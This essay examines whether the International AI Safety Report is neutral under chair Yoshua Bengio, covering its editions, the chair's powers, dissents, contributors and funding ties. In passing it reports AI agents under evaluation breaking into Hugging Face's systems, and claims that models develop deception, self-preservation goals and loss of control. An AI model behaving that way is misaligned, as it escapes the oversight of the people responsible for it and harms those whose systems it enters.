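# The neutrality of the International AI Safety Report under Yoshua Bengio as chair

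## The report, its chair and the question of bias

The International AI Safety Report synthesizes published research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks. About thirty governments back the report, and independent researchers write it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired every edition. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks that underlie current AI. He also campaigns publicly about catastrophic risks from AI, including human extinction. A chair who campaigns on a report's subject can bias it, knowingly or not, so readers need a way to tell whether Bengio has biased this one.

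### Origin and editions

The project began at the AI Safety Summit that the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement dated 2 November, announced that 29 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed to support a report on the science of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The UK had commissioned Bengio to chair the report and would supply a secretariat, the administrative staff. The writers were to summarise existing research rather than produce their own, keep to a "narrowly defined scope" of frontier risks and capabilities, and make no policy recommendations. This agreement, the Bletchley mandate, fixed much of the report's subject before drafting began.

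The governments wanted an agreed set of facts for later negotiations. When he accepted the task, Bengio likewise called it essential to establish "the scientific lay of the land" before countries could start to work together. His statement appeared in *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, an announcement from Mila, the Montreal AI institute he founded.

| Date | Edition | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|
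| May 2024 | Interim report | AI Seoul Summit; 75 experts contributed |
| January 2025 | First full report | AI Action Summit, Paris; 96 experts contributed |
| October 2025 | First Key Update | New capabilities and what they mean for risk |
| November 2025 | Second Key Update | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| February 2026 | Second full report | India AI Impact Summit; over 100 experts contributed |

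Bengio (2024) called the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a first attempt that had no doubt missed some perspectives and evidence. The full report needed an update before it was published. The writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, OpenAI then announced striking test results for a new model called o3, and Bengio (2025) added a signed note about them to *International AI Safety Report* before its publication in January. Later that year, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced two Key Updates, which were shorter texts between the full editions. It announced the first on 15 October in *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* and the second on 25 November in *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

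For the second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", their term for risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Each participating government nominates a member of the Expert Advisory Panel, which advises the chair. The panel had nominees from 30 countries in January 2025 and from 29 in 2026, when the United States was no longer listed.

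The February 2026 report appears to be the latest edition as of early December 2026, and there seems to be no public announcement of who will chair the next. According to the UK government's web page for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK agreed with the other countries to keep running the secretariat until the report has a long-term international home, and Bengio was to stay on as chair for 2025. He also led the 2026 edition. The interim report and both full reports came out ahead of international summits. The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), so a third edition in the first half of that year would fit the pattern.

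### What Bengio has said in public

When Bengio took the post on 2 November 2023, he had already signed two public warnings published by campaigning organisations. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it. The statement gives no probability, date or policy, but it clearly identifies extinction as a risk, and Bengio's position on that point was public when the UK government appointed him.

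The rest of the sequence dates from after the appointment, and most of it is in Bengio's own words. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported Bengio's claim that companies racing for dominance could be bringing extinction closer by creating machines with "preservation goals" of their own. The article appeared on 1 October 2025, two weeks before the First Key Update, and its headline put the danger within ten years.

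In January 2026, Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had seen no way to solve the problem. His research at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025, had since made him "very confident" that developers could build AI without hidden goals. He did not withdraw his warning, and he hoped that a method for doing this would arrive before the leading companies' systems grew powerful enough for their faults to cause terrible problems.

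That interview appeared on 15 January, and the second full report came out on 3 February. Speaking as chair, Bengio called the gap between technological progress and effective safeguards "a critical challenge" in the Office of the Chair's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). He went further in *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with the AI policy publication Transformer, where he said that this gap "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

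In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In mid-September, Bengio told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms. In the interview, which BNN Bloomberg ran as *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), he said that AI might one day not need people to act in the physical world, and then "one extreme could be the destruction of humanity". He acknowledged that this was an extreme, and added that the shutdown of a banking system would also be very serious.

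A week later, on 23 September, Bengio told the UN Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", though he also described the future as "uncertain and debated" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is difficult or impossible. He did not use the word "extinction". He asked for licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance, and a duty on developers to show independent experts that a system is safe before they train or deploy it. These demands were much more specific than anything he had signed in 2023. On 24 November, CBS News put another such warning from him in a headline, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

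The speeches and interviews of autumn 2026 came more than half a year after the latest edition, so they cannot show what shaped its wording. But they affect how people read it now, and they would also matter for a further edition under the same chair. The two signatures of 2023 and the warning of October 2025 are better evidence of what Bengio believed while work on the existing editions was under way.

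### The complaint and the defence

One can object to the arrangement without accusing Bengio of bad faith. Synthesising research involves many small choices, such as which studies to include, which finding to put first, and whether to write that a risk "could" or "may well" materialise. The chair appoints the people who make most of these choices and, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their disclaimer, bears ultimate responsibility for the result. Bengio has ranked extinction risk with nuclear war, so his reputation depends a good deal on how the evidence turns out. He told Goldman that this kind of pressure leads to "motivated cognition", the habit of shutting out thoughts that threaten one's self-image, and that he saw it both in the AI companies and in his own earlier career. Safety campaigners are not obviously immune to it. On this view, the ban on policy recommendations gives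 little protection either. If the writers conclude that safeguards lag behind capabilities, it is easy to infer that governments should act, and the chair can say so in interviews. His campaign then gains authority from a text that some thirty governments support.

Defenders of the governments' choice can point out that leading AI scientists have opinions about AI risk and disagree with each other. Of the three who shared the 2018 Turing Award, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are alarmed, while Yann LeCun does not think that today's systems pose catastrophic risks. A chair without a view would have been less expert or less candid, and because Bengio's views are public, readers can check the text against them. Over a hundred experts also contributed to the 2026 edition, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists well known for their scepticism about AI catastrophe,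 and government nominees reviewed the draft. The writing is often milder than Bengio's interviews. In the interim report, Bengio and his co-writers described the likelihood of loss of control as "debated among researchers" and recorded that some experts thought a slowdown of progress by far the most likely course. The contributors to both of the first two editions said that they continued to disagree on questions "minor and major". Bengio has also shown that he can change his mind, announcing in January 2026 that he had become more optimistic.

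Much of the criticism concerns Bengio's motive and opportunity to bias the report, while much of the defence concerns the safeguards against bias and the results. Both sides can be right, because a chair can have the motive and opportunity to bias a report and still not do so.

### Three senses of neutrality

People disagree about the report's neutrality partly because they use the word "neutral" for different things. If a town commissioned a report on whether to add fluoride to its drinking water, "neutral" could describe the rules for producing the report, its text or its reputation.

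Procedural neutrality means having rules that keep any one person's opinion from deciding the result. The town might appoint twelve authors, give each an equal vote on every paragraph and rotate the chair monthly. If ten of the twelve belong to the same pressure group, the report will probably still be lopsided, even though nobody has broken a rule.

A text is neutral in content if it represents the evidence and the spread of expert opinion in fair proportion. The town could get such a text without any procedure if it gave the whole job to one retired dentist, nobody reviewed her work, and she happened to write a scrupulous survey.

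Perceived neutrality is readers' belief that a report is fair. If a dentist who once led a march for fluoride writes a survey on it, half the town may dismiss the survey without reading it. They might have accepted a slanted survey from a stranger with no known opinions.

Each sense of neutrality requires its own kind of evidence. One can judge the procedure by reading the rules and asking who used them, the content by comparing the text with the research behind it, and perception by looking at how governments, journalists and the public viewed the report. People often use evidence about one sense to support claims about another. Bengio's interviews, for example, bear directly on perceived neutrality but only weakly on the content of any chapter. A similar distinction applies to the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline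 Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on that panel's links to donors who had financed AI companies, which gave readers a reason to distrust the panel whether or not its work was slanted.

The public assurances about the International AI Safety Report are mostly procedural and concern outside influence. Bengio thanked the UK government for agreeing that the scientists should have "complete independence", and the UK government said that neither industry nor governments had influenced the content. These assurances protect the writers, including Bengio, from ministers and companies, but they do not address his own influence as chair. The rules relevant to that are the principles and procedures he agreed with the Expert Advisory Panel.

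### A test for the chair's influence

Even if the report clearly favoured Bengio's opinions, other people or pressures could have been the cause. A choice of content therefore counts as Bengio's influence only if that explains it better than four rival explanations do.

The governments' mandate is one explanation for the report's focus. The declaration that countries signed at Bletchley Park, which Bengio and colleagues cite for their choice of focus, singled out the safety risks of frontier AI, including misuse, issues of control and cybersecurity. Any chair would have had to cover loss of control, so the presence of a chapter on it is no evidence of whether Bengio is biased. The mandate explains less well how long the chapter is or how grave its wording is. The declaration also recognised wider concerns, including fairness and privacy, so it did not dictate every decision about scope.

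The UK secretariat could also have influenced the report. It is based in the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that works on the security risks of advanced AI, and its staff organised the review of drafts. The 2026 edition lists fourteen secretariat members, nine from the UK institute and five from Mila, which Bengio founded, so any influence the secretariat had is hard to separate from the chair's.

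The other contributors' own opinions may also explain what the report says. Hinton, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, all senior advisers to the 2026 edition, signed the extinction statement, as did Atoosa Kasirzadeh, one of the edition's writers. They might well have given the same advice or written the same passages under a different chair. But the chair appointed the senior advisers, and the writers work under his authority, so their agreement with him may result from his choices. Contributors' own opinions are a more convincing explanation in the case of people whom governments picked, such as Yi Zeng, China's nominee to the panel for the first two editions, who also signed.

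The last alternative explanation to bias is a change in the evidence, which is often the most plausible one in a field that moves this quickly. Bengio's note on o3 is a useful test. He alone signed it, and he used it to say that the trends behind the results could have "profound implications for AI risks". But he wrote it because OpenAI announced the results after the writers had finished, and he stated in it that there was not yet any evidence about the model's effects in the real world. A chair with no interest in extinction risk would also have had good reason to publish something similar. The note shows that Bengio can add his own text, but it is very weak evidence of bias.

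The Hugging Face break-in will raise the same issue for the next edition. If the 2027 edition is more pessimistic about loss of control than the 2026 one, the break-in would be an obvious cause other than the chair. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI judged in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present together in a real system. Bengio co-chairs that panel, so its agreement with him is not an independent check. Assessments in which he had no part would be stronger evidence.

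The test tends to miss real influence by the chair. The UK commissioned Bengio after he had signed both warnings, and it may have wanted a chair who took frontier risks seriously. Where the mandate and Bengio's views favour the same conclusion, readers cannot separate their effects from the text alone, so the test will treat any real influence as unproven. Omissions are even harder to assess, because the text does not show which studies the writers left out. The most informative passages are those where Bengio's known opinions and the other pressures would lead to different conclusions, such as a warning that goes further than the research cited for it or a doubt that he would be unlikely to voice in an interview.

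## What powers the chair has over the text

For at least the first two editions, Bengio had the formal power to decide the wording of every sentence in the report. This power came from the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, a set of principles and procedures published on 1 February 2024, three months after his appointment.

### The rules of February 2024

The document opens with general principles. The writers should include experts with a wide range of views, weigh evidence with "objectivity and impartiality", report where experts agree, explain where and why they disagree, and stay neutral on policy. These principles also bind the chair, but the rules don't assign anyone else to judge whether he follows them.

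Paragraph 17 matters most for the question of bias. It gives the chair "final decision-making authority" over the report's scope, the membership of the writing team and the content, including the final wording. Other paragraphs let him appoint the senior advisers, chair the panel's meetings and decide any dispute the panel cannot settle.

| Decision | Who advises | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Panel and secretariat | Chair |
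| Who writes the report | Panel and secretariat | Chair |
| Who the senior advisers are | Secretariat | Chair |
| Final wording | Panel and secretariat | Chair |
| Disputes that remain after panel meetings | Panel and secretariat | Chair |
| Who sits on the panel | Nobody named | Governments and the UN |
| Whether to record a differing view | Nobody named | The panel member who disagrees |

The Bletchley mandate limited the first of these powers, because the governments had already confined the report to frontier AI. Bengio still had a good deal of discretion within that limit. He restricted the interim report to general-purpose AI and wrote that he was confident this was right.

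The rules provide no vote, no appeal and no way to hand a decision to someone else if the chair has a personal stake in it. The panel must meet at least twice for each report, and Bengio presides when its members criticise a text he is responsible for. Committee chairs commonly do this, but the members of most committees can outvote their chair.

Accounts differ on who made these rules. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, wrote that the UK government had set the procedures "unilaterally" and given the chair "full editorial control". They were not hostile to the project. One of them, Kwan Yee Ng, was on the interim report's writing team, and they called limitations of this sort "inevitable compromises" in such a new and urgent project. The UK government later said that the chair and the panel had agreed the principles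 and procedures. Both accounts can be true if British officials drafted the rules and the chair and panel then accepted them. In that case, the panel's members knew early on that Bengio could overrule them, and Bengio agreed to his own powers.

There is a reasonable case for giving the chair strong powers. The interim report took about six months, and a text that needed the consent of thirty governments would have taken much longer. Governments might also have diluted it. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio named the UN's climate panel as an inspiration. Governments approve that panel's summaries line by line, but no government has to approve his report. However, the report could stay independent of governments without leaving the final decision to one person. The writers could vote on disputed passages, for instance, or two chairs with opposing opinions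 about AI risk could share the decision.

### Whether the rules still apply

The rules on the chair's powers were written to cover only the interim report and the full report of January 2025. Paragraph 14 calls for a review and an update before any further report, but no updated version appears to be public. The change log on the UK government's web page for the rules shows only one change between publication and July 2025, a new list of panel members. The project has since moved to its own website.

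Bengio's powers over the 2026 edition are therefore less certain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) described an arrangement much like the old one, in which the chair leads and the panel advises. They did not say who settles disputes or whether panel members can still have a dissent recorded. The old rules probably carried over in practice, but the 2026 edition falls short of the 2024 principles on this point, since they call for a process that is "open and publicly known".

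The description of the panel changed. In his foreword to the interim report, Bengio thanked its members for comments that had helped to shape the report's scope. By November 2025, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) stated in its list of contributors that the panel had "provided technical feedback only", and the 2026 edition uses the same phrase. The phrase appears next to a statement that the panel endorses no particular policy, so it may be meant to reassure governments that their nominees have not committed them to anything. Taken literally, though, it describes a smaller role than the panel had in 2024, since technical feedback would not include, for example, a complaint that the whole report is too gloomy.

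### One sentence from draft to print

Suppose a writer drafts the sentence "Humans may well lose control of AI within ten years." The 2024 rules and the 2026 edition's account of its review process together show what would happen to it.

Each writer belongs to a team that Bengio appointed and works under a chapter lead and two lead writers. Outside specialists read the early draft. If a sentence gives a figure of ten years, for example, one of them might point out that none of the cited studies supports it. The team can delete the figure or keep it, since Bengio and colleagues commit only to incorporating comments "where appropriate". If the team keeps the sentence, it goes into a consolidated draft for the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society groups.

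The secretariat collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. If one country's nominee wants "may well" changed to "might" and another wants to keep it, for example, Bengio and the secretariat have to seek a wording that the whole panel can accept. If they cannot find one, Bengio chooses. The panel receives a near-final version, and a nominee whose wording was not chosen can have the disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix.

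Only panel members have this right, which excludes the senior advisers and the specialist who noticed the unsupported figure. A writer who loses the argument still gets what the rules call "shared credit" for the result.

Bengio may also have influenced the sentence before anyone asked him to rule on it, because he chose the team and the writer probably knew his opinion. The first draft matters a great deal, since a reviewer can get a phrase changed much more easily than an entire framing. But Bengio could also use his authority to soften the sentence. He could strike out "may well" over the objections of a more alarmed writer, and a chair who worried about looking biased might do that.

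The rules do not require the secretariat to publish drafts, comments or the chair's reasons. Readers see only the final text, so they cannot tell how often Bengio overruled the panel or in which direction. Publishing the panel's comments and the responses to them would help readers judge the report's neutrality more than any assurance of independence would.

### Ireland's objections

The interim report contains a page of differing views, and both views on it come from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. He was then at Science Foundation Ireland, a state body that funded research.

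His first objection was that the general tone was "excessively negative". He granted that the report described the future of AI as open, but he thought its language could make the outlook for humanity seem bleak whatever anyone did. This, he thought, could weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

In the second, he asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the spread of information, and to discuss regulatory approaches as well as technical solutions. He also asked for coverage of human-rights assessments, which examine how a system could affect people's rights before anyone develops or deploys it. He called their absence a "significant omission".

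The objection to the tone is the closest thing in the interim report to an official complaint of bias towards Bengio's opinions. But Seoighe was not a sceptic about AI risk. In Business Post's *UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*, an interview from shortly before publication, he called the report crucial to avoiding a belated rush to regulate. In his second objection, he asked for the report to cover more risks, mostly ones closer to present harms than to extinction. He worried about the bleak tone partly because it would make the report less effective, a concern that Bengio, as a campaigner, might well share.

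Seoighe was the only one of the 32 panel members to object on record that the tone was too negative, but others may have agreed. If each member who felt that way had a one-in-ten chance of saying so on record, one objection is about what we would expect from ten such members. If the chance was nine in ten, Seoighe was probably alone. Nobody outside the process knows which figure is closer.

Panel members had reasons to keep quiet. The interim report printed each objection under a name and a country, and some members were government officials, for whom open dissent could be a diplomatic matter. The UK government also expected members to promote the findings at home, according to its list of the panel. Other members may have won changes to earlier drafts and had nothing left to object to.

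The lack of further objections is still some evidence in Bengio's favour. The panel included nominees from China, Saudi Arabia and the United States, whose governments have very different interests in AI. Any of them could have had a dissent recorded, and more of them probably would have if the text had read like advocacy. Bengio also printed a criticism of the report's tone, so the procedure worked at least once, although recording a dissent leaves the disputed wording unchanged.

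In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025), Seoighe described his role as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts and named three academics. His objections may therefore have represented a small group, which would make a simple count of dissenters even less informative.

### What Bengio promised and what changed

The interim report includes a signed note by the chair just before the differing views. Bengio wrote that a balanced discussion had been "especially important" to him, and that decisions about scope had left many important issues with brief coverage or none. He wanted the contributors to choose the next edition's priorities together, and offered some suggestions.

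Bengio expected the next edition to cover more of the literature, to be more explicit in some cases about how convincing a study was given its methods, and to assess the state of the science with more nuance. He also wanted a clearer definition of which kinds of AI were in scope. The writers had taken no input from companies, to avoid conflicts of interest, and had consulted very few civil society organisations. Bengio now invited both to submit evidence. He also promised more on the environment and on the "AI divide", the unequal access to AI's benefits around the world.

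He did not mention the tone or human-rights assessments. Yet Seoighe seems to have got much of what he wanted on human rights. He told Silicon Republic in January 2025 that Ireland had objected to earlier drafts on this subject and that the team had dealt with the objection in later versions. Susan Leavy, one of the three academics he named, had become a senior adviser. The article contains no complaint from him about the tone. He said the report's purpose was to examine "what can go wrong", which suggests he had accepted its focus on risk.

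Some of these gains did not last. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope for 2026. They described the report as a complement to other assessments that deal with human rights and fairness, and dropped the separate section on the environment. Bengio wrote that "extensive consultation" came first, so the narrowing was not simply his own idea. Still, control over scope matters a great deal, because a panel member can get a missing subject added to one edition and find it out of scope in the next.

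Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition lists a section of differing views in its table of contents, although a footnote could still contain a dissent. Panel members still had the right to enter a differing view in the January 2025 edition. The contributors still disagreed on some questions, so the lack of a section does not mean they were unanimous. It is unclear whether anyone offered panel members this option for the 2026 edition.

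### Whose views the report represents

The interim report includes a disclaimer that it "does not represent the views of the Chair", any individual contributor or any government. The January 2025 report uses the same wording, but the 2026 report changes it to "does not necessarily represent". All three also state that the chair has ultimate responsibility for the report and has overseen it from beginning to end.

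The older wording is hard to take literally. Bengio could change any sentence, so he was at least willing to accept every sentence in print, and he surely agrees with many of them. The wording most likely means that the report is a survey of research and should not be read as his personal statement, and "not necessarily" expresses that better. It would be a mistake to treat the added word as an admission that the 2026 text is closer to his opinions, since a lawyer or a careful copy-editor could have suggested it.

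A second assurance is in more obvious tension with the rules. The first two editions state that the experts writing the report, "led by the Chair", "collectively had full discretion" over its content, and the 2026 edition replaces "collectively" with "jointly". But paragraph 17 of the rules gives Bengio alone the final decision on content.

The two statements are compatible if "full discretion" means independence from ministers and companies, which the team as a whole had, with Bengio as its head. But "jointly" is misleading as a description of how the team made decisions, because the 2024 rules would have let Bengio print his own wording even if all the writers preferred another.

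Bengio may rarely or never have forced a claim on the report's experts. The 2026 edition has roughly 150 pages of text on subjects from biology to labour economics, and no chair could write or closely check all of it without relying on specialists. They also have reputations to protect, and could resign or complain in public if he made them accept a claim that the evidence did not support. These restrain Bengio, but they depend on who the experts are and how willing they are to oppose him, and the rules guarantee neither.

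The abstract of Bengio (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, mentions over 100 contributors and then attributes full discretion to "these independent experts", which suggests that the advisers and government nominees shared it. In the report itself, only the writing team has that discretion, and the nominees gave technical feedback.

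## Who writes and reviews the report, and what interests they have

How willing the experts are to resist Bengio depends partly on what they believed before he appointed them. All three main editions list every writer and senior adviser with an employer, so readers can check how often he chose people who already agreed with him.

### Sorting the contributors

One workable way to group the people involved is by their public positions, research and employers. The first group is concerned with catastrophic risk. Its members signed the 2023 extinction statement, or co-wrote *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a warning that Bengio, Hinton and others published in October 2023, or their research or employer deals mainly with extreme risks from advanced AI. The second group consists of sceptics and specialists in present harms. They publicly dispute dramatic predictions about AI, or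 their research or employer deals mainly with harms that are already documented. More than half of the writers fit neither group.

| Edition | Writers | Catastrophic risk | Sceptical or present harms | Senior advisers | Catastrophic risk | Sceptical or present harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 17 | 4 | 3 | 26 | 6 | 3 |
| January 2025 | 30 | 7 | 5 | 32 | 6 | 5 |
| February 2026 | 33 | 11 | 4 | 24 | 4 | 5 |

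The group counts are minimums, since some contributors have probably taken positions that few people noticed.

Stuart Russell, who has long warned that people could lose control of AI, advised all three editions. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of methods for making AI follow human intentions, advised only the first and then joined the US AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Hinton joined the advisers in January 2025. The 2026 writers included David Duvenaud, a Toronto computer scientist who has argued that humanity could gradually lose its influence to AI. They also included Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar from Forethought, which studies the transition to far more powerful AI, and Charlotte Stix from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

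On the other side, Arvind Narayanan and Alondra Nelson also advised all three editions. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who joined the report's writers in 2025, wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book on exaggerated claims about AI. Nelson, a sociologist, led the US government's work on a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". The economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects modest economic gains from AI and worries about its effects on workers, became an adviser in January 2025. Deborah Raji, known for exposing racial and gender bias in facial recognition, wrote for the first two editions.

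By 2026, the balance among the advisers had shifted towards the sceptics and present-harm specialists, who slightly outnumbered the catastrophic-risk group. Among the writers it had shifted the other way, and the catastrophic-risk group outnumbered them by 11 to 4. Most of that gap came from recruitment. Of the 20 new writers, eight belong to the catastrophic-risk group and three to the sceptics and present-harm specialists, including one who belongs to both. All 17 writers of the interim report stayed for the 2025 edition, but 17 of that edition's 30 writers did not return for 2026, and both groups lost more than half their members.

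That person is Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher known for work on the ethics of language models and the harms they cause. She also signed the extinction statement, so the rule counts her twice. Sam Manning studies AI's effects on jobs, but the rule puts him in the first group because he works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute concerned with the arrival of very advanced AI. Ben Garfinkel, a writer of the 2025 report, is in that group because he directed the same institute, although he is known for criticising the classic arguments for AI catastrophe. A person's employer is poor evidence of their beliefs, but employers alone would place eight of the eleven people in the first group in 2026.

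The count also depends on which subjects are classed as present harms. In the January 2025 edition, Tobin South led the sections on privacy and Shayne Longpre led the one on copyright. Chinasa Okolo, another of its writers, studies global inequality. If all three subjects count as present harms, the second group had eight writers in 2025, one more than the first. South, Longpre and Okolo did not write for the 2026 edition, so counting these subjects does not narrow that year's gap. The lists therefore provide little evidence of a lopsided writing team in the first two editions, but considerably more in the third.

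Part of the reason is the narrower scope, since an edition without a copyright section does not need a copyright specialist. The choice of writers reflects the topics they were supposed to cover as well as Bengio's preferences, but he had the final say on both the topics and the hiring.

The lists also leave out the most committed people at either end of the debate over AI risk, such as Yann LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer best known for arguing that advanced AI would very probably kill everyone.

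### Who held the lead posts

The writers' influence on the report varies a great deal, which a count of them doesn't show. Tiancheng Hu, a doctoral student, co-wrote only the section on current capabilities in the 2026 edition, according to the University of Cambridge's *MMLL PhD student contributes to International AI Safety Report 2026*. The lead writers worked on the whole text. Senior advisers can comment on all of it but do not draft it.

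For the first two editions, Sören Mindermann was scientific lead and Daniel Privitera was lead writer. Mindermann worked at Mila and had written *Managing AI Risks* with Bengio and others. Privitera ran the KIRA Center, a German think tank on AI risk, and had co-written an article with Bengio for *Time* magazine in November 2023. Bengio gave the two most important posts to people who had just joined him in public arguments about AI safety, which is the clearest sign in the lists that his appointments favoured his own outlook. An innocent explanation is that he had about six months to produce the interim report, so he turned to people he had already worked with.

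Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl replaced them as lead writers for 2026. The contributor list describes Clare only as "Independent". He previously worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to StationLM, a podcast-summary service. Prunkl, a philosopher at the French research institute Inria, has written about AI's effects on human autonomy and is closer to the present-harm side than any other lead. One of the three chapter leads under them, Malcolm Murray, came from SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses how companies manage AI risks. No lead writer, scientific lead or chapter lead in any edition fits the sceptical group.

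The change of leads was also only partial. Bengio and colleagues list Privitera and Mindermann as advisers to the chair during the planning phase, from February to July 2025, and as consultants after that. In the Second Key Update, Bengio described them as interim leads for 2026. They probably had some part in the decision to narrow the scope.

### What the sceptics have said

Kapoor defended the report when he spoke to Ali (2025) for *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, shortly after US Vice President J.D. Vance had told the Paris summit that restricting AI's development would be a mistake. Kapoor complained that the debate had shifted in recent years from evidence to "speculation and existential risks", and he thought Vance was partly reacting to that. But he valued the report for giving an overview of the evidence and for showing what experts with "wildly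 different opinions" could agree on and where they disagreed.

Kapoor seems to have had real influence on at least one subject. He led the section on open models, which anyone can download and run. He argued there that people should judge such a model by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what existing technology already makes possible. He gave the example of a 2023 MIT class that tried to show how a language model could help someone make a bioweapon, and told Ali that all the information involved was also on Wikipedia. Giving him that section suggests that the chair was not trying to make AI look as dangerous as possible.

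Princeton published the interview to publicise its own researchers' work, so Kapoor was unlikely to attack the report in it. But he criticises AI research for a living, and he came back to write for the 2026 edition. Narayanan remained an adviser. No contributor appears to have disowned any edition, although some may have left quietly, and contributors have a reason not to disparage a report that carries their names. Kapoor was also talking about the broad 2025 edition, and no sceptic seems to have defended the narrower 2026 edition in a similar way.

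### LawZero and its funders

Bengio's largest declared outside interest is LawZero, which he launched in June 2025. It is developing "Scientist AI", a system meant to understand and predict the world without having goals of its own. Developers could use it to monitor AI agents and block dangerous actions. Riehl (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that LawZero justifies this work by pointing to evidence that leading models are developing deception, self-preservation and misaligned goals.

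Bengio and his colleagues assess the same kind of evidence in the International AI Safety Report. If they found it weak, donors and governments would have less reason to support LawZero. Bengio does not stand to get rich from LawZero, because it is a non-profit, but his research programme and much of his reputation depend on its success. He had warned about AI for two years before he founded it, so his opinions did not come from its funding, though the funding could make them harder for him to abandon.

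LawZero started with about US$30 million from private donors and later won a grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. The first donors included Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 pause letter, according to *Time*. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia, which makes most of its money from the AI boom. The sort of slowdown that many of the other donors might welcome would probably hurt Nvidia, so LawZero's backers do not all have the same interests.

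In September 2026, Canada and Germany awarded LawZero CAN$300 million (about US$216 million), according to *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026), though LawZero's announcement (2026) says "up to" that amount. If it all arrives, the two governments will have given about six times as much as private donors had by August 2025. Riehl quoted LawZero's claim that its non-profit structure keeps it "insulated from market and government pressures", which is harder to accept when two governments provide most of its funding.

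The two governments that now fund Bengio's laboratory also nominate members of the Expert Advisory Panel, who scrutinise his drafts. A nominee might hesitate to accuse him of exaggerating risks that the nominee's own government has just spent a large sum to address.

The dates limit how much LawZero could have influenced the report. It did not exist when the first two editions came out, and the September award came seven months after the third. But the Canadian government had signed a letter of intent to fund it by 19 February 2026, sixteen days after the third edition came out, so the two were probably in talks while Bengio was finishing the report. The award could matter more for a 2027 edition.

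### Mila and the British government

Mila, the institute Bengio founded, supplied two of the ten secretariat staff named in the January 2025 edition and five of the fourteen named in 2026. The secretariat recruits the writers and advises Bengio on whom to choose, so some of the people giving him this advice worked at Mila.

The British government also paid Mila. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that in April 2025 the government gave notice of a £720,000 contract for the institute without competition. The first reason it gave was Mila's "unique relationship" with Bengio as chair. The money may have covered only the institute's work on the report, which would be ordinary. Kahl also noted that Bengio had joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British research-funding programme, and led a LawZero project that it funded.

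Kahl argued that each role could be properly governed while no one checked how the roles fit together. His argument does not show that Bengio broke a rule or approved his own grant. But the AI Security Institute hosts the report's secretariat and also runs the Alignment Project, so it has several reasons to stay on good terms with Bengio. That would make it awkward for the institute to investigate a complaint about his conduct as chair.

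### Companies as reviewers

Bengio kept AI companies out of the interim report, which gave non-profits a larger share of the outside advice. Governments could nominate whomever they liked to the panel, though, and Japan's nominee, Hiroaki Kitano, worked for Sony. Bengio thanked five British organisations for their comments, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a think tank on extreme risks) and the Ada Lovelace Institute (which works mainly on AI's effects on people and society today). He also thanked Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement.

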